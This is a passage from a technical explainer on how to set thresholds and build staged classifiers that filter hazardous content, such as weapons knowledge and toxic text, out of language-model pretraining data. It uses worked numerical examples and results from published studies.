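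The threshold mattered less for the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Lowering it nearly fiftyfold, from 0.5 to 0.0105, raised the share of final-stage training documents removed from 2.02% to 4.96%. The classifier scored only documents that contained at least two terms from a word list, so it missed hazardous documents with fewer at any threshold. The documents it scored made up 9.36% of the total, which was the most it could have removed.

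Scores are easier to interpret when each has a written definition. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A document with mild profanity scores 1, and one with unqualified financial or medical advice scores 2. Brief mentions of weaponry or crime without detail score 3, strong profanity and extremist beliefs score 4, and violent threats or instructions for harmful acts score 5. Most of the web documents they graded scored 0. They proposed that every published dataset come with a "safety report card" showing how its documents are distributed across these scores.

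A larger measurement followed a year later. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran the same team's classifier on about 500 million documents from the Olmo 3 training mix. Adding up their figures from the top gives the removed share for each possible threshold:

| Score | Share of documents | Removed share if the filter removes this score and above |
|---|---|---|
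| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| 0 | 77.4% | 100% |

Minder and colleagues treated documents scoring 3 or above as harmful. These documents held 5.5% of the tokens, slightly more than their share of the document count, so they were somewhat longer than average.

A scale with six values has only five useful thresholds. The 77.4% of documents that score 0 are tied, so a developer looking for hazardous ones among them has to review them in random order, and the last stretch of the curve is a straight line. If those documents hold just 1% of the hazard, reaching 99.5% recall means reviewing every document that scores 1 or more plus half of those that score 0, or 61% of the corpus.

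Most of the highest-scoring text is not very dangerous. An audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe confirmed that rating for only 2.7% and found 61% to be benign. If the 2.7% rate held across the one or two percent of documents with the highest scores, only a few documents in every ten thousand would be severe, plus any severe ones that scored lower.

Some of this over-scoring is deliberate. Maini and colleagues wanted high recall, so they ran two classifiers and kept the higher of the two scores. When training their larger embedding classifiers (networks that turn a text into a list of numbers and score it from those numbers), they also weighted mistakes on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as mistakes on safe ones. With different choices, fewer texts in the same corpus would have received high scores.

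Other errors were clear misjudgments. One language model the team tried as a grader gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing illegal activity. The team used neither model for its final scores, but these cases show how harmless text can reach the top of a ranking.

### When some documents matter far more than others

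Recall as defined so far counts documents, so missing a vague forum post costs as much as missing a complete set of instructions. *Severity-weighted recall* counts harm instead:

severity-weighted recall = total severity of the hazardous documents caught ÷ total severity of all hazardous documents

Count recall and severity-weighted recall can differ widely when severity has a heavy tail. Suppose severity among the 400,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus follows the Pareto distribution above, with a tail index of 1.16. The worst 2,600 or so documents then account for half the harm. A filter that missed only those documents would have a count recall of 99.3% and a severity-weighted recall of 50%. A filter that caught only the worst 80,000 would have a count recall of 20% and a severity-weighted recall of 80%.

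A developer who wants to reduce harm should therefore rank documents by expected hazard rather than by the probability of being hazardous, which maximises count recall. Most classifiers estimate only that probability. Ranking by it serves both goals if severity is unrelated to how recognisable a document is. That assumption is risky because a crude post full of alarming words is easy to recognise, while a dry technical paper may look like ordinary science and be more useful to a weapons maker.

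The 0-to-5 scale can't supply the missing weights because it only ranks kinds of content, so a 5 is not five times as harmful as a 1. The ranking suits a general-purpose filter for unpleasant text. A filter that removed scores of 4 and above would remove strong profanity and keep brief mentions of weaponry, the opposite of what someone worried about weapons would want.

Specialists have to judge how to weight documents by severity, and the result can depend heavily on how they grade a handful of them. A simple count is easier for another team to check, but it also involves a choice of weights, because it treats every document as equally severe. Reporting recall separately for two or three bands of severity avoids having to decide how many minor documents equal one severe one.

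Both measures also add up documents as if the harm from each were independent of the others. Ten copies of the same page count ten times, although a model might learn nearly as much from one. Conversely, two documents might be dangerous only in combination, which scoring each document separately will not detect.

### Sources rich in hazard

Hazardous documents may also cluster by source. If they do, a developer can consider a document's source along with its score, and set stricter thresholds for sources where hazardous documents are more common.

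Suppose 4 million of the 400 million documents in the invented corpus are scientific papers, and these include half of the hazardous documents. Prevalence is then 5% among papers and 0.05% everywhere else. If a score is equally likely for hazardous and harmless text, a paper with that score has a 5% chance of being hazardous, and a web page with the same score has a 0.05% chance. Applying one threshold to both therefore wastes effort on web pages and lets through papers that are more likely to be hazardous than those pages.

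In the bell-curve model, with the averages three standard deviations apart in both groups, a single threshold at 95% recall flags 35 million harmless documents. If the developer instead sets a threshold for each group, so that a document at the threshold is equally likely to be hazardous in either group, the filter flags about 19 million at the same overall recall. Recall rises to 99.8% among papers and falls to 90% elsewhere.

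In exchange, the filter now flags 44% of the harmless papers, compared with 9% under the single threshold. If reviewers check the flagged documents, this is a good use of their time. If the developer deletes everything flagged, the model loses nearly half of the harmless scientific literature, and saving about 17 million web pages may not be worth that loss. The calculation assumes that every harmless document is an equal loss, which is least accurate for the sources where hazard is concentrated. It also assumes that the classifier separates hazardous from harmless papers as well as it does web pages, but specialised science is probably harder to tell apart.

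Few measurements exist of how concentrated hazardous content is, and some depend on the filter used. O'Brien and colleagues found that the vast majority of documents removed from their final training stage came from scientific papers and DCLM, a large web corpus. But those two sources supplied 51.6 million of the 89.1 million documents in that stage, so they would have accounted for a large share of the removals even if hazardous content were spread evenly. The team had also trained the filter mainly on papers, which makes it more likely to flag them.

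Their spot checks also found many false positives, including a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked harmless. A high removal rate for a source can therefore result from the classifier performing badly on it rather than from hazardous content.

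The same caution applies to fine-tuning data. When Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of the examples in Tulu 3, their gradient filter removed 41.0% of WildGuardMix, a set of safety-related prompts, and 9.2% of PersonaHub. The judge that rated content removed 44.3% and 15.5%, respectively. The two filters are very different, yet both removed a much larger share of the safety data, which suggests a real difference between the sources, but nobody checked how many of the removed examples were harmful.

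Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, came closer to measuring true prevalence, though for extremist and hateful text rather than weapons. They had four language models search 200,000 random documents from Dolma for text that met any of three definitions of extremism, then had another model recheck the flagged documents. The four models flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents each, and the recheck narrowed that range to between 217 and 280.

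Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the surviving texts. She classed ten as extremist and six as hate speech. The rest included news reports and heated political argument. The researchers therefore estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 documents were extremist or hateful, or one in 2,000, which is half the prevalence in the invented corpus. They call this a lower bound because they had no practical way to check the documents that the first models had rejected.

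They also looked for concentration by source and found little. The 16 documents that Mattheis confirmed all came from different websites, many of them from comments on message boards and general information sites. Most of the openly extremist sites contributed only one document to the sample. One notorious discussion board contributed five, so they think some filtering by web address was warranted, but they conclude that it would be of limited help.

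The sample was too small, though, to rule out that the hazardous documents are concentrated on relatively few websites. Each sampled document stands for about 25,000 in the full corpus of some 5 billion, so a website with 1,000 hazardous documents had only about a 4% chance of appearing. Because the 16 extremist documents came from 16 different websites, one or two giant sites are unlikely to hold most of the extremist text. But the text could still be concentrated in several thousand medium-sized sites rather than scattered over the entire web, and if so, a list of their addresses would be easy to apply.

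Filtering by source can work well where communities label their own content. From Dolma's Reddit data, Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or unsuitable for work, including any forum where more than 10% of posts carried an adult-content tag. That cut-off removes fewer than nine untagged posts for every tagged one, whereas the filter in the worked example removes 53 harmless documents for every hazardous one. Weapons-related knowledge has no equivalent tag, and much of it is likely to appear in journals that a developer wants to keep.

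Rich sources also supply more hazardous examples. In the invented corpus, a specialist who labels 10,000 random documents will find about ten hazardous ones, while one who labels 10,000 papers will find about 500. Maini and colleagues faced a similar shortage when building a classifier, since most of their 30,000 web documents were safe. They added 3,000 examples from the message board 4chan and 3,000 from each of two public collections of toxic text.

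A sample that favours sources rich in hazardous content overstates prevalence unless the developer weights the results. Suppose a team labels 5,000 papers and 5,000 other documents, and finds 250 hazardous papers and three other hazardous documents. The unweighted prevalence would be 2.5%. To correct it, the team scales each group up to its real size. Each hazardous paper found represents 800 papers, which gives 200,000, and each of the other three represents 79,200 documents, which gives about 238,000. The corrected prevalence is 0.11%, close to the true 0.1%. Finding one fewer hazardous document outside the papers would have lowered the estimated number of hazardous documents in the corpus by 79,200.

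## Choosing the threshold

A classifier ranks the documents, but the developer still has to decide how far down the ranking to remove or review them. Different ways of deciding can lead to very different thresholds for the same classifier.

### Four rules

A developer who has promised to catch a given share of hazardous documents can work from a recall target. They score a sample of hazardous documents and set the threshold so that, say, 95% of the sample scores above it. The sample has to resemble the hazardous documents in the corpus, but it doesn't need a realistic proportion of harmless documents, because prevalence alone doesn't affect recall, as *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) notes. The sample also has to be large. With 200 examples, the ten lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold, and a few wrong labels among them can move it a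 long way. The rule doesn't limit how much data is lost, so it suits a hazard so serious that the developer would accept almost any loss to remove it.

A budget limits how many documents are reviewed or removed, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. If reviewers can read 1 million of the invented corpus's 400 million documents, the threshold is the score of the document ranked one millionth. This rule is the easiest to apply because it needs no labels. It suits a fixed team of reviewers, or a developer who needs a certain amount of text left for training. But the threshold barely changes with the amount of hazardous content. If the next batch of web pages held twice as many hazardous documents, filtering with the same budget would miss roughly twice as many.

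A developer can also weigh the two kinds of error against each other, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out. Let *p* be the probability that a document is hazardous, C_fp the cost of removing a harmless document and C_fn the cost of missing a hazardous one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the document then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Removal is the cheaper choice when

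p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If one miss is as bad as 999 wrong removals, the developer should remove every document with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hazardous. The developer can therefore be right to remove a document that is almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank, which may reasonably block a large card payment that is probably genuine.

The losses can differ from one document to another. When *p* is small, the rule amounts to removing a document if its expected hazard is greater than its value as training text, so the threshold should be lower for very dangerous documents and higher for very useful ones. Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different baselines, a mistake he found in a well-known set of loan data. A developer who counts useful text as a loss when it is removed and also as a gain when it is kept has counted the same text twice.

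Nobody knows how much harm a missed document does, but every threshold implies a ratio between that harm and the harm of a wrong removal. In the bell-curve model with averages three standard deviations apart, a document right at the threshold for 95% recall has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being hazardous, so a developer who stops there is treating one miss as about as bad as 1,500 wrong removals. At 99% recall, the figure is about 12,000. A team that can't estimate this ratio in advance may find it easier to say whether those figures look too high or too low.

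The last rule is to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter scores well only if both are high. The table shows the results of applying all four rules to the invented corpus with the same bell-curve classifier.

| Rule | Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Hazardous documents missed |
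|---|---|---|---|
| Recall target of 95% | 95% | 35 million | 20,000 |
| Budget of 1 million flagged documents | 55% | 0.8 million | 182,000 |
| Lowest expected cost, with one miss as bad as 999 wrong removals | 93% | 27 million | 27,000 |
| Highest F1 | 36% | 0.16 million | 255,000 |

With this classifier, no threshold achieves 95% recall while flagging at most a million documents. Meeting both requirements would take average scores for hazardous and harmless documents that are about 4.6 standard deviations apart. It is better for a developer to discover this before training than to meet one requirement and overlook the other.

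### Why F1 suits neither rare nor very harmful text

In this example, the threshold with the highest F1 misses nearly two-thirds of the hazardous documents. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) explains why. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. F1 is twice the number of hazardous documents caught, divided by the sum of the number of documents flagged and the total number of hazardous documents. Flagging one more document that has probability *p* of being hazardous adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1.

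The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1, which is 0.41 in the example, so documents are removed above a probability of about 20%. This treats one miss as equivalent to about four wrong removals. If a better classifier reached an F1 of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 45% and one miss would count as only 1.2 wrong removals, although the documents would be just as dangerous. The weight given to a miss should depend on the harm it could cause, but maximizing F1 makes it depend on the classifier's performance.

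At the other extreme, Lipton and his co-authors prove that if a classifier gives every document the same score, flagging all of them maximises expected F1. In the invented corpus, this would delete every document and give an F1 of 0.002. They found a milder version of the problem when tagging biomedical papers with 26,853 subject labels. Maximising the average F1 across labels meant frequently applying rare labels that the classifier could no longer recognise.

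F1 also depends on the share of hazardous documents in the test set. If a developer tuned the bell-curve classifier for F1 on a set that was half hazardous, the resulting threshold would give 94% recall but flag 29 million harmless documents in the real corpus. Tuning on text with the real prevalence gives 36% recall and flags 0.16 million harmless documents. The worked example's filter, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test set and 0.037 on the corpus. F1 can help to compare classifiers on a single test set, which is how Chen and colleagues used it, but it is a poor way to set the threshold.

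### Scores and probabilities

The expected-cost rule requires a probability. Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, which is at best a probability for the mixture of documents they were trained on. Developers usually add extra hazardous examples to that mixture, because a random sample would contain hardly any. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which deals with medical tests, describes such over-representation as a common reason for prevalence to differ between training and use.

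The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 99% is odds of 99. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document is hazardous are the product of two numbers. One is how much more often such a document turns up among hazardous text than among harmless text, and the other is the odds of hazard before anyone looks at the document. Changing the prevalence changes only the latter, so

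odds in the corpus = odds from the score × (odds of hazard in the corpus ÷ odds of hazard in the training data)

A classifier trained on data in which 34% of the examples were hazardous needs its scores corrected for the invented corpus, where 0.1% are. The training odds are 0.34 ÷ 0.66, or 0.515, and the corpus odds are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, so the developer has to divide the odds from every score by about 515. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/515, a probability of about 0.2%. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, which become 0.19, a probability of about 16%, so even a document with that score is probably harmless.

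Running the same calculation backwards gives the score at which to set the threshold for a given cost of a miss:

| Wrong removals as bad as one miss | Remove if the probability exceeds | Threshold on the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.998 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.84 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.34 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 0.005 |

A sensible threshold can therefore be far below 0.5, and the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used is not strange in itself. A threshold of 0.5 is not neutral either. For this classifier, it means counting one miss as equal to 515 wrong removals, a ratio determined entirely by how many hazardous examples the developer happened to collect.

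Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, tested an equivalent correction on 26 datasets, using decision trees trained on equal numbers of common and rare examples. The correction lowered the error rate by an average of 10.6% (relative) and made results worse on only one dataset. Weiss and Provost note that practitioners sometimes leave the bias in on purpose when missing the rare class is the more serious mistake. But the rare class made up at least 3.9% of every dataset, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the correction works when that share is 0.1%.

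The formula holds only if the training data and the corpus differ in prevalence alone. Elkan states this condition, and filters for rare hazards are likely to violate it. O'Brien and colleagues included general biology among their harmless training examples so that the classifier would learn to distinguish ordinary from hazardous biology. If biology makes up half of the harmless examples in training but only 1% of the harmless documents in the corpus, the odds that a biology document is hazardous are 50 times what the simple correction gives. A biology document with a score of 0.5 would then have about a 9% chance of being hazardous, not 0.2%.

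The scores may also have been inaccurate as probabilities from the start. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that ranks examples correctly but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. For a filter, that means labelling a sample of documents with scores near the proposed threshold and counting how many are hazardous. If the developer wants to stop where 1 in 1,000 documents is hazardous, a sample of 5,000 should contain about five hazardous documents. This takes a lot of labelling and gives only a rough estimate, but it tests the proportion that the cost rule uses.

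None of this matters for a recall target or a budget, because those two rules use only the order of the documents.

### Where a small change matters

The effect of moving a threshold depends on how many documents have scores near it, so its exact position is unimportant only where few hazardous or harmless documents score near it. In the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation from the hazardous documents' average score raises recall by 4 percentage points and flags another 0.2 million harmless documents. Lowering it by the same amount from the harmless documents' average score flags another 16 million harmless documents and raises recall by 0.04 points, or about 150 hazardous documents.

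*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) removed documents from C4 at five toxicity thresholds. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered data, after fine-tuning both on dozens of question-answering tests.

| Toxicity threshold | Training data kept | Change in average question-answering performance |
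|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Between 0.9 and 0.3, lowering the threshold by 0.1 removed another 4.5% to 7.5% of the data each time. By contrast, most scores from Dolma's classifiers were near 0 or 1, with few in between. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no standard meaning across classifiers, even for the same kind of content, and its meaning may change when a developer retrains a classifier. Reporting the share of data removed alongside the threshold gives other teams a figure they can compare.

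### Testing thresholds on trained models

The falling scores in that table could come from having less text or from losing particular text. When the team removed 27% of C4 by quality score, average performance rose by 1.2%, but removing 24% by toxicity score lowered it by 2.0%. The amounts removed were similar, so the choice of text must have mattered. C4 documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, so the toxicity filter was discarding a good deal of well-written prose.

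The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. That is a problem for a developer building a content moderator. It matters less for weapons, where a model that cannot recognise the material may be close to what the developer wants. The smaller differences in the experiment deserve little weight, because the team had the resources for only one training run for each setting. For example, performance on biomedical questions fell by 3.3% at a threshold of 0.5 but by 2.5% at the stricter 0.3.

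Chen and colleagues carried out a sweep of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. At each threshold, they compared two models trained from scratch on the same number of examples, one on unfiltered data and one on data without the documents above that threshold. They measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, and useful abilities with tests of natural science, mathematics, code, prose and general knowledge.

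Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin above chance fell by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. None of the useful abilities fell significantly. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

This is good evidence that a threshold can reduce hazardous knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but the effect is small. The medium-sized unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the filtered one kept two-thirds of it. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the relative drop could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. A threshold picked after seeing the results of a sweep also tends to look better than it is, unless the developer retests it on fresh questions. Chen and colleagues give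 neither the filter's recall on the real corpus nor the share of documents it removed, so their threshold of 0.939 is of no use to anyone with a different classifier.

The sweep also compared filters. Adding a list of hazardous names to the main classifier made no consistent difference. Adding a second check by a larger language model had worked best on synthetic test documents, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who chose the filter and threshold only from scores on the synthetic documents would have picked the worst option.

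To apply the expected-cost rule, a developer needs to know how much useful ability a model loses at each threshold and how much hazardous knowledge is removed. Training models on data filtered at different thresholds provides both measurements, but each threshold requires another training run, and the results may not hold for a much larger model. A practical compromise is to test a range of thresholds on small models, rule out those that do visible damage, and choose among the rest using a recall target or a budget.

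### The cost of losing harmless text

The value of C_fp depends on whether the developer can replace a removed document. If the developer has spare text, losing an ordinary web page does almost no harm. If not, a developer who removes 5.09% of the corpus can still train on the original number of tokens by going through the remainder 1.05 times. O'Brien and colleagues did much the same. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that all their models trained on 550 billion tokens, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

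Text may become more valuable as computing power grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on each version, repeating the data many times. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Among models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, those trained on the full sample did best at predicting three collections of text.

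Even documents with their words in random order could help. When the researchers added them to the original sample, larger models eventually did better than they had on that sample alone, at least when the amount added was moderate. The researchers suggest that a model can still learn from a shuffled sentence that "France" and "Paris" belong together.

Researchers estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection would start to outperform training on data selected by one standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. This figure may be far off, because they extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and the collection is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. They expect filtering to remain important while computing is scarce.

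The filters in these experiments select for quality, not hazard, and the mildest discarded about half of the text. The experiments therefore don't show that removing 5% would hurt the model much, and they give no reason to keep dangerous documents. They do weaken the assumption that wrongly removing badly written or repetitive pages does no harm. A developer with enough compute to train on everything available should set C_fp higher than one who uses only a small part of the web.

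Filters can remove mentions of some groups of people at higher rates than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 documents, and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. They used Wikidata, a public database, to sort the people by gender and origin. A word list of the kind used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while one toxicity classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%. The word list also removed 3.0% of the mentions of women from formerly colonised countries or minorities and 1.6% of those of men from the same groups.

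Part of this gap reflects what the filters targeted, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed was pornographic actor. The study also covers only people well known enough to have a database entry, and it tested each classifier at a single threshold, so it can't show whether a lower threshold would widen the gap. A weapons filter would probably affect other groups, perhaps people from countries whose weapons programmes are often in the news. A developer can check this by measuring the false-positive rate for each group at every threshold they are considering.

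A weapons filter is likely to do the most serious harm in chemistry and biology, where Chen and colleagues saw the main damage. An average false-positive rate can hide this harm. If the invented corpus held 2 million harmless microbiology documents and the filter removed 60% of them, those 1.2 million documents would be only 6% of the filter's false positives, and the overall rate could still be 5%. Replacing them with random web pages would restore the amount of text but not the microbiology content.

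O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit this loss in the final stage of training. They had designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little. In one version, they replaced the removed documents with others that contained at least two terms from their word list but that the classifier had judged acceptable, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Replacement makes each wrong removal less damaging, so a lower threshold is easier to justify. But it can't restore facts that appear only in the removed documents, and a low threshold is most likely to remove such facts where harmless research is closest to the hazard.

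## Reviewing in stages when the best classifier is too expensive

A developer can only apply a threshold to documents that a classifier has scored, and the best classifiers cost too much to run on a whole corpus. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier was a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy on weapons content. It reached an F1 of 0.96 on their synthetic test documents. They scanned the corpus with a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reached 0.94. They also trained a simple word-based classifier that was orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model, and compiled a list of names that cost even less to match.

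A developer can use these tests in stages instead of choosing one. A test that needs little compute runs on every document, and only the documents it flags go on to a test that needs more.

### What each stage costs and what it loses

The average cost of filtering a document is

cost per document = c₁ + s₁ × c₂ + s₂ × c₃ + …

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of running each stage on one document, s₁ is the share of the corpus that reaches the second stage, and s₂ is the share that reaches the third.

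Suppose a cheap test flags 98% of the hazardous documents in the invented corpus and 8% of the harmless ones. It sends 32.4 million documents, or 8.1% of the corpus, to a second classifier. If that classifier costs 1,000 times as much per document as the cheap test, the average cost per document is 1 + 0.081 × 1,000, or about 82 units, compared with 1,000 for running the classifier on everything. The second stage accounts for 81 of those units, so a cheaper first test would save less than 1 unit. A first test that cost ten times as much but sent on half as many documents would reduce the average to about 50 units.

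The recall of the whole filter is

recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

where each *r* is a stage's recall among the hazardous documents that reach it. With 98% at the first stage and 95% at the second, the filter catches 93.1%. In the invented corpus, the first test clears 8,000 hazardous documents and the classifier clears another 19,600, so 27,600 stay in the training data. No later stage can recover the first 8,000, because they never get that far. Even a perfect classifier at the second stage would only raise recall to 98%.

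Developers usually measure a classifier's recall on a full test set, not on the documents an earlier stage passes on. Multiplying the two stages' recall figures to get overall recall therefore assumes that their errors are independent. With stages this good, the assumption makes little difference. Overall recall would be 93% if the stages missed entirely different documents and 95% if the classifier also missed everything the first test missed. But with two stages at 80% recall, overall recall could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

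The false-positive rates multiply too. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents it receives, the whole filter removes 0.4% of harmless documents, or 1.6 million. Assuming independence is much riskier here, because both stages are likely to flag a harmless paper full of worrying words. A classifier that flags 5% of all harmless documents would flag 19.98 million if it ran on the whole corpus. In the worst case, all of them are among the 32 million documents that the first test sends on, so staging reduces computation but doesn't reduce the amount of harmless text removed.

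### Letting any detector remove a document

A developer can also run detectors in parallel and remove a document if any of them flags it. A hazardous document then survives only if every detector misses it, so for two detectors with independent errors

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

The table compares the arrangements for the same two tests, assuming independent errors throughout.

| Arrangement | Recall | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
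|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier alone | 95% | 20 million | 1.9% |
| In series | 93.1% | 1.6 million | 19% |
| In parallel | 99.9% | 50 million | 0.8% |

The 99.9% is the least reliable number in the table. It holds only if the two detectors tend to miss different documents, and detectors built from the same English-language papers probably miss many of the same ones. If the classifier caught nothing that the first test had missed, parallel recall would be 98%. Running the two in parallel also saves little computing, since the classifier still has to score every document the first test didn't flag.

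Parallel flagging makes more sense for a narrow detector that rarely flags harmless documents. Suppose a list of known addresses catches 2,760 of the 27,600 hazardous documents that the staged filter misses, and wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000. Adding the list would remove about 14 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one, whereas lowering the bell-curve classifier's threshold to go beyond 95% recall would remove 1,500 or more. A developer can also combine the two arrangements by running several low-compute tests in parallel and sending everything they flag to one compute-intensive classifier. The first stage then misses less, but the second has more documents to review.

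In Chen and colleagues' threshold tests, neither arrangement improved on the fine-tuned classifier alone. The list of names may have added nothing because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing them. The large model, as a second stage in series, could only return documents to the training data, so some loss of recall was to be expected. But the reduction in hazardous knowledge disappeared, which suggests that the large model cleared many of the documents that contribute most to that knowledge.

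### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues published the most detailed account of a staged filter for hazardous knowledge. To build the word list for the first stage, they used a large language model to search 15,231 papers on the target subjects for scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. They then used it to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept only the 6,178 terms that were common enough in the target papers relative to general biology papers.

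The filter searches every document for these terms and sends any document that contains at least two for further review. It sent on about 34.5 million of the 409.9 million pretraining documents (8.42%), and the other 375 million went directly into the training data. The search needs only ordinary processors, and a developer can split it among as many as are available.

The second stage is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classification. It can process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the filter applies the any-chunk rule to longer documents. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, about a third of them on the target subjects. The training documents included papers, rewritten papers, and web documents that the word list had flagged and a large language model had then labelled. Including flagged web documents was sensible because the second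 stage only receives documents that the first stage has flagged, and a classifier trained mainly on recipes and match reports would get little practice at telling those documents apart.

On a test set of expert-labelled and rewritten papers, the word list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. After the team added the labelled web documents, recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%. The slight rise in recall is uninformative because the word list had selected all of the added documents. The precision figures don't apply to the web, since more than a third of the test documents were on the target subjects and many of the rest were general biology papers. Based on the published figures, the word list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the larger test set, but only 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. The team did not measure recall on the corpus itself, and the test-set recall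 may overestimate it because the test set came largely from the same collection as the word list.

In the final training stage, the classifier returned 47% of the flagged documents to the training data at the lower threshold and 78% at the higher one. This reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96% and 2.02%, respectively. On the pretraining data, which contained less science, the higher threshold removed only 0.94%.

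The classifier was most useful on text that the word list handled poorly. It cleared many of the flagged StackExchange posts but also flagged most of the scientific papers that the word list had flagged. Either those papers did contain the target knowledge, or the classifier could not distinguish it from neighbouring biology much better than the word list could. The removed shares do not show which explanation is correct.

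The two stages also let a developer vary the filter during training. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues let the word list remove pretraining documents outright and used the classifier only in the final part of training, where losing scientific text would matter more. They trained other models with both filter stages throughout, or with the word list alone. All the filtered models learned much less of the target knowledge than the unfiltered one.

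### How much the word list saved

O'Brien and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to build the filter and run both stages on all the training data. They compared this total with the 3.14 × 10²² operations needed to train one model with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Job | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling documents with a large language model | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
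| Generating synthetic training examples | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Running the classifier on final-stage data | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

About 70% of the computing went into preparing the classifier and 30% into running it. These figures exclude the word lookups, which took very little computing by comparison.

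Without the word list, the classifier would have had to score every document. If documents were equally long, scoring all of the pretraining data would have taken 0.22% ÷ 0.0842, or about 2.6% of the training computation. Including the final-stage data brings this to 2.9%. The word list therefore saved computation equal to about 2.6% of one training run. The true saving was probably smaller, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the flagged documents would be longer than average.

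Filtering looks like a larger share of training when measured in processor time, at 18% rather than 0.83%. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train a model. Some of the processors may have been idle while others looked up words or loaded data, and the classifier probably used the hardware much less efficiently than training did. If the classifier took up all 2,880 processor-hours, running it on every document at the same speed would have needed about 33,500, more than twice as many as training. A developer should therefore time a filter on a sample of real documents before deciding whether the first stage is necessary.

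The comparison also depends on the size of the model being trained. Filtering a given corpus takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of that model, but training takes more as the number of parameters rises. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, classifying everything would take about 0.3% of the operations used in training. If the developer of a large model screens the text with a word list before running such a small classifier, the filter loses recall and saves very little compute relative to training.

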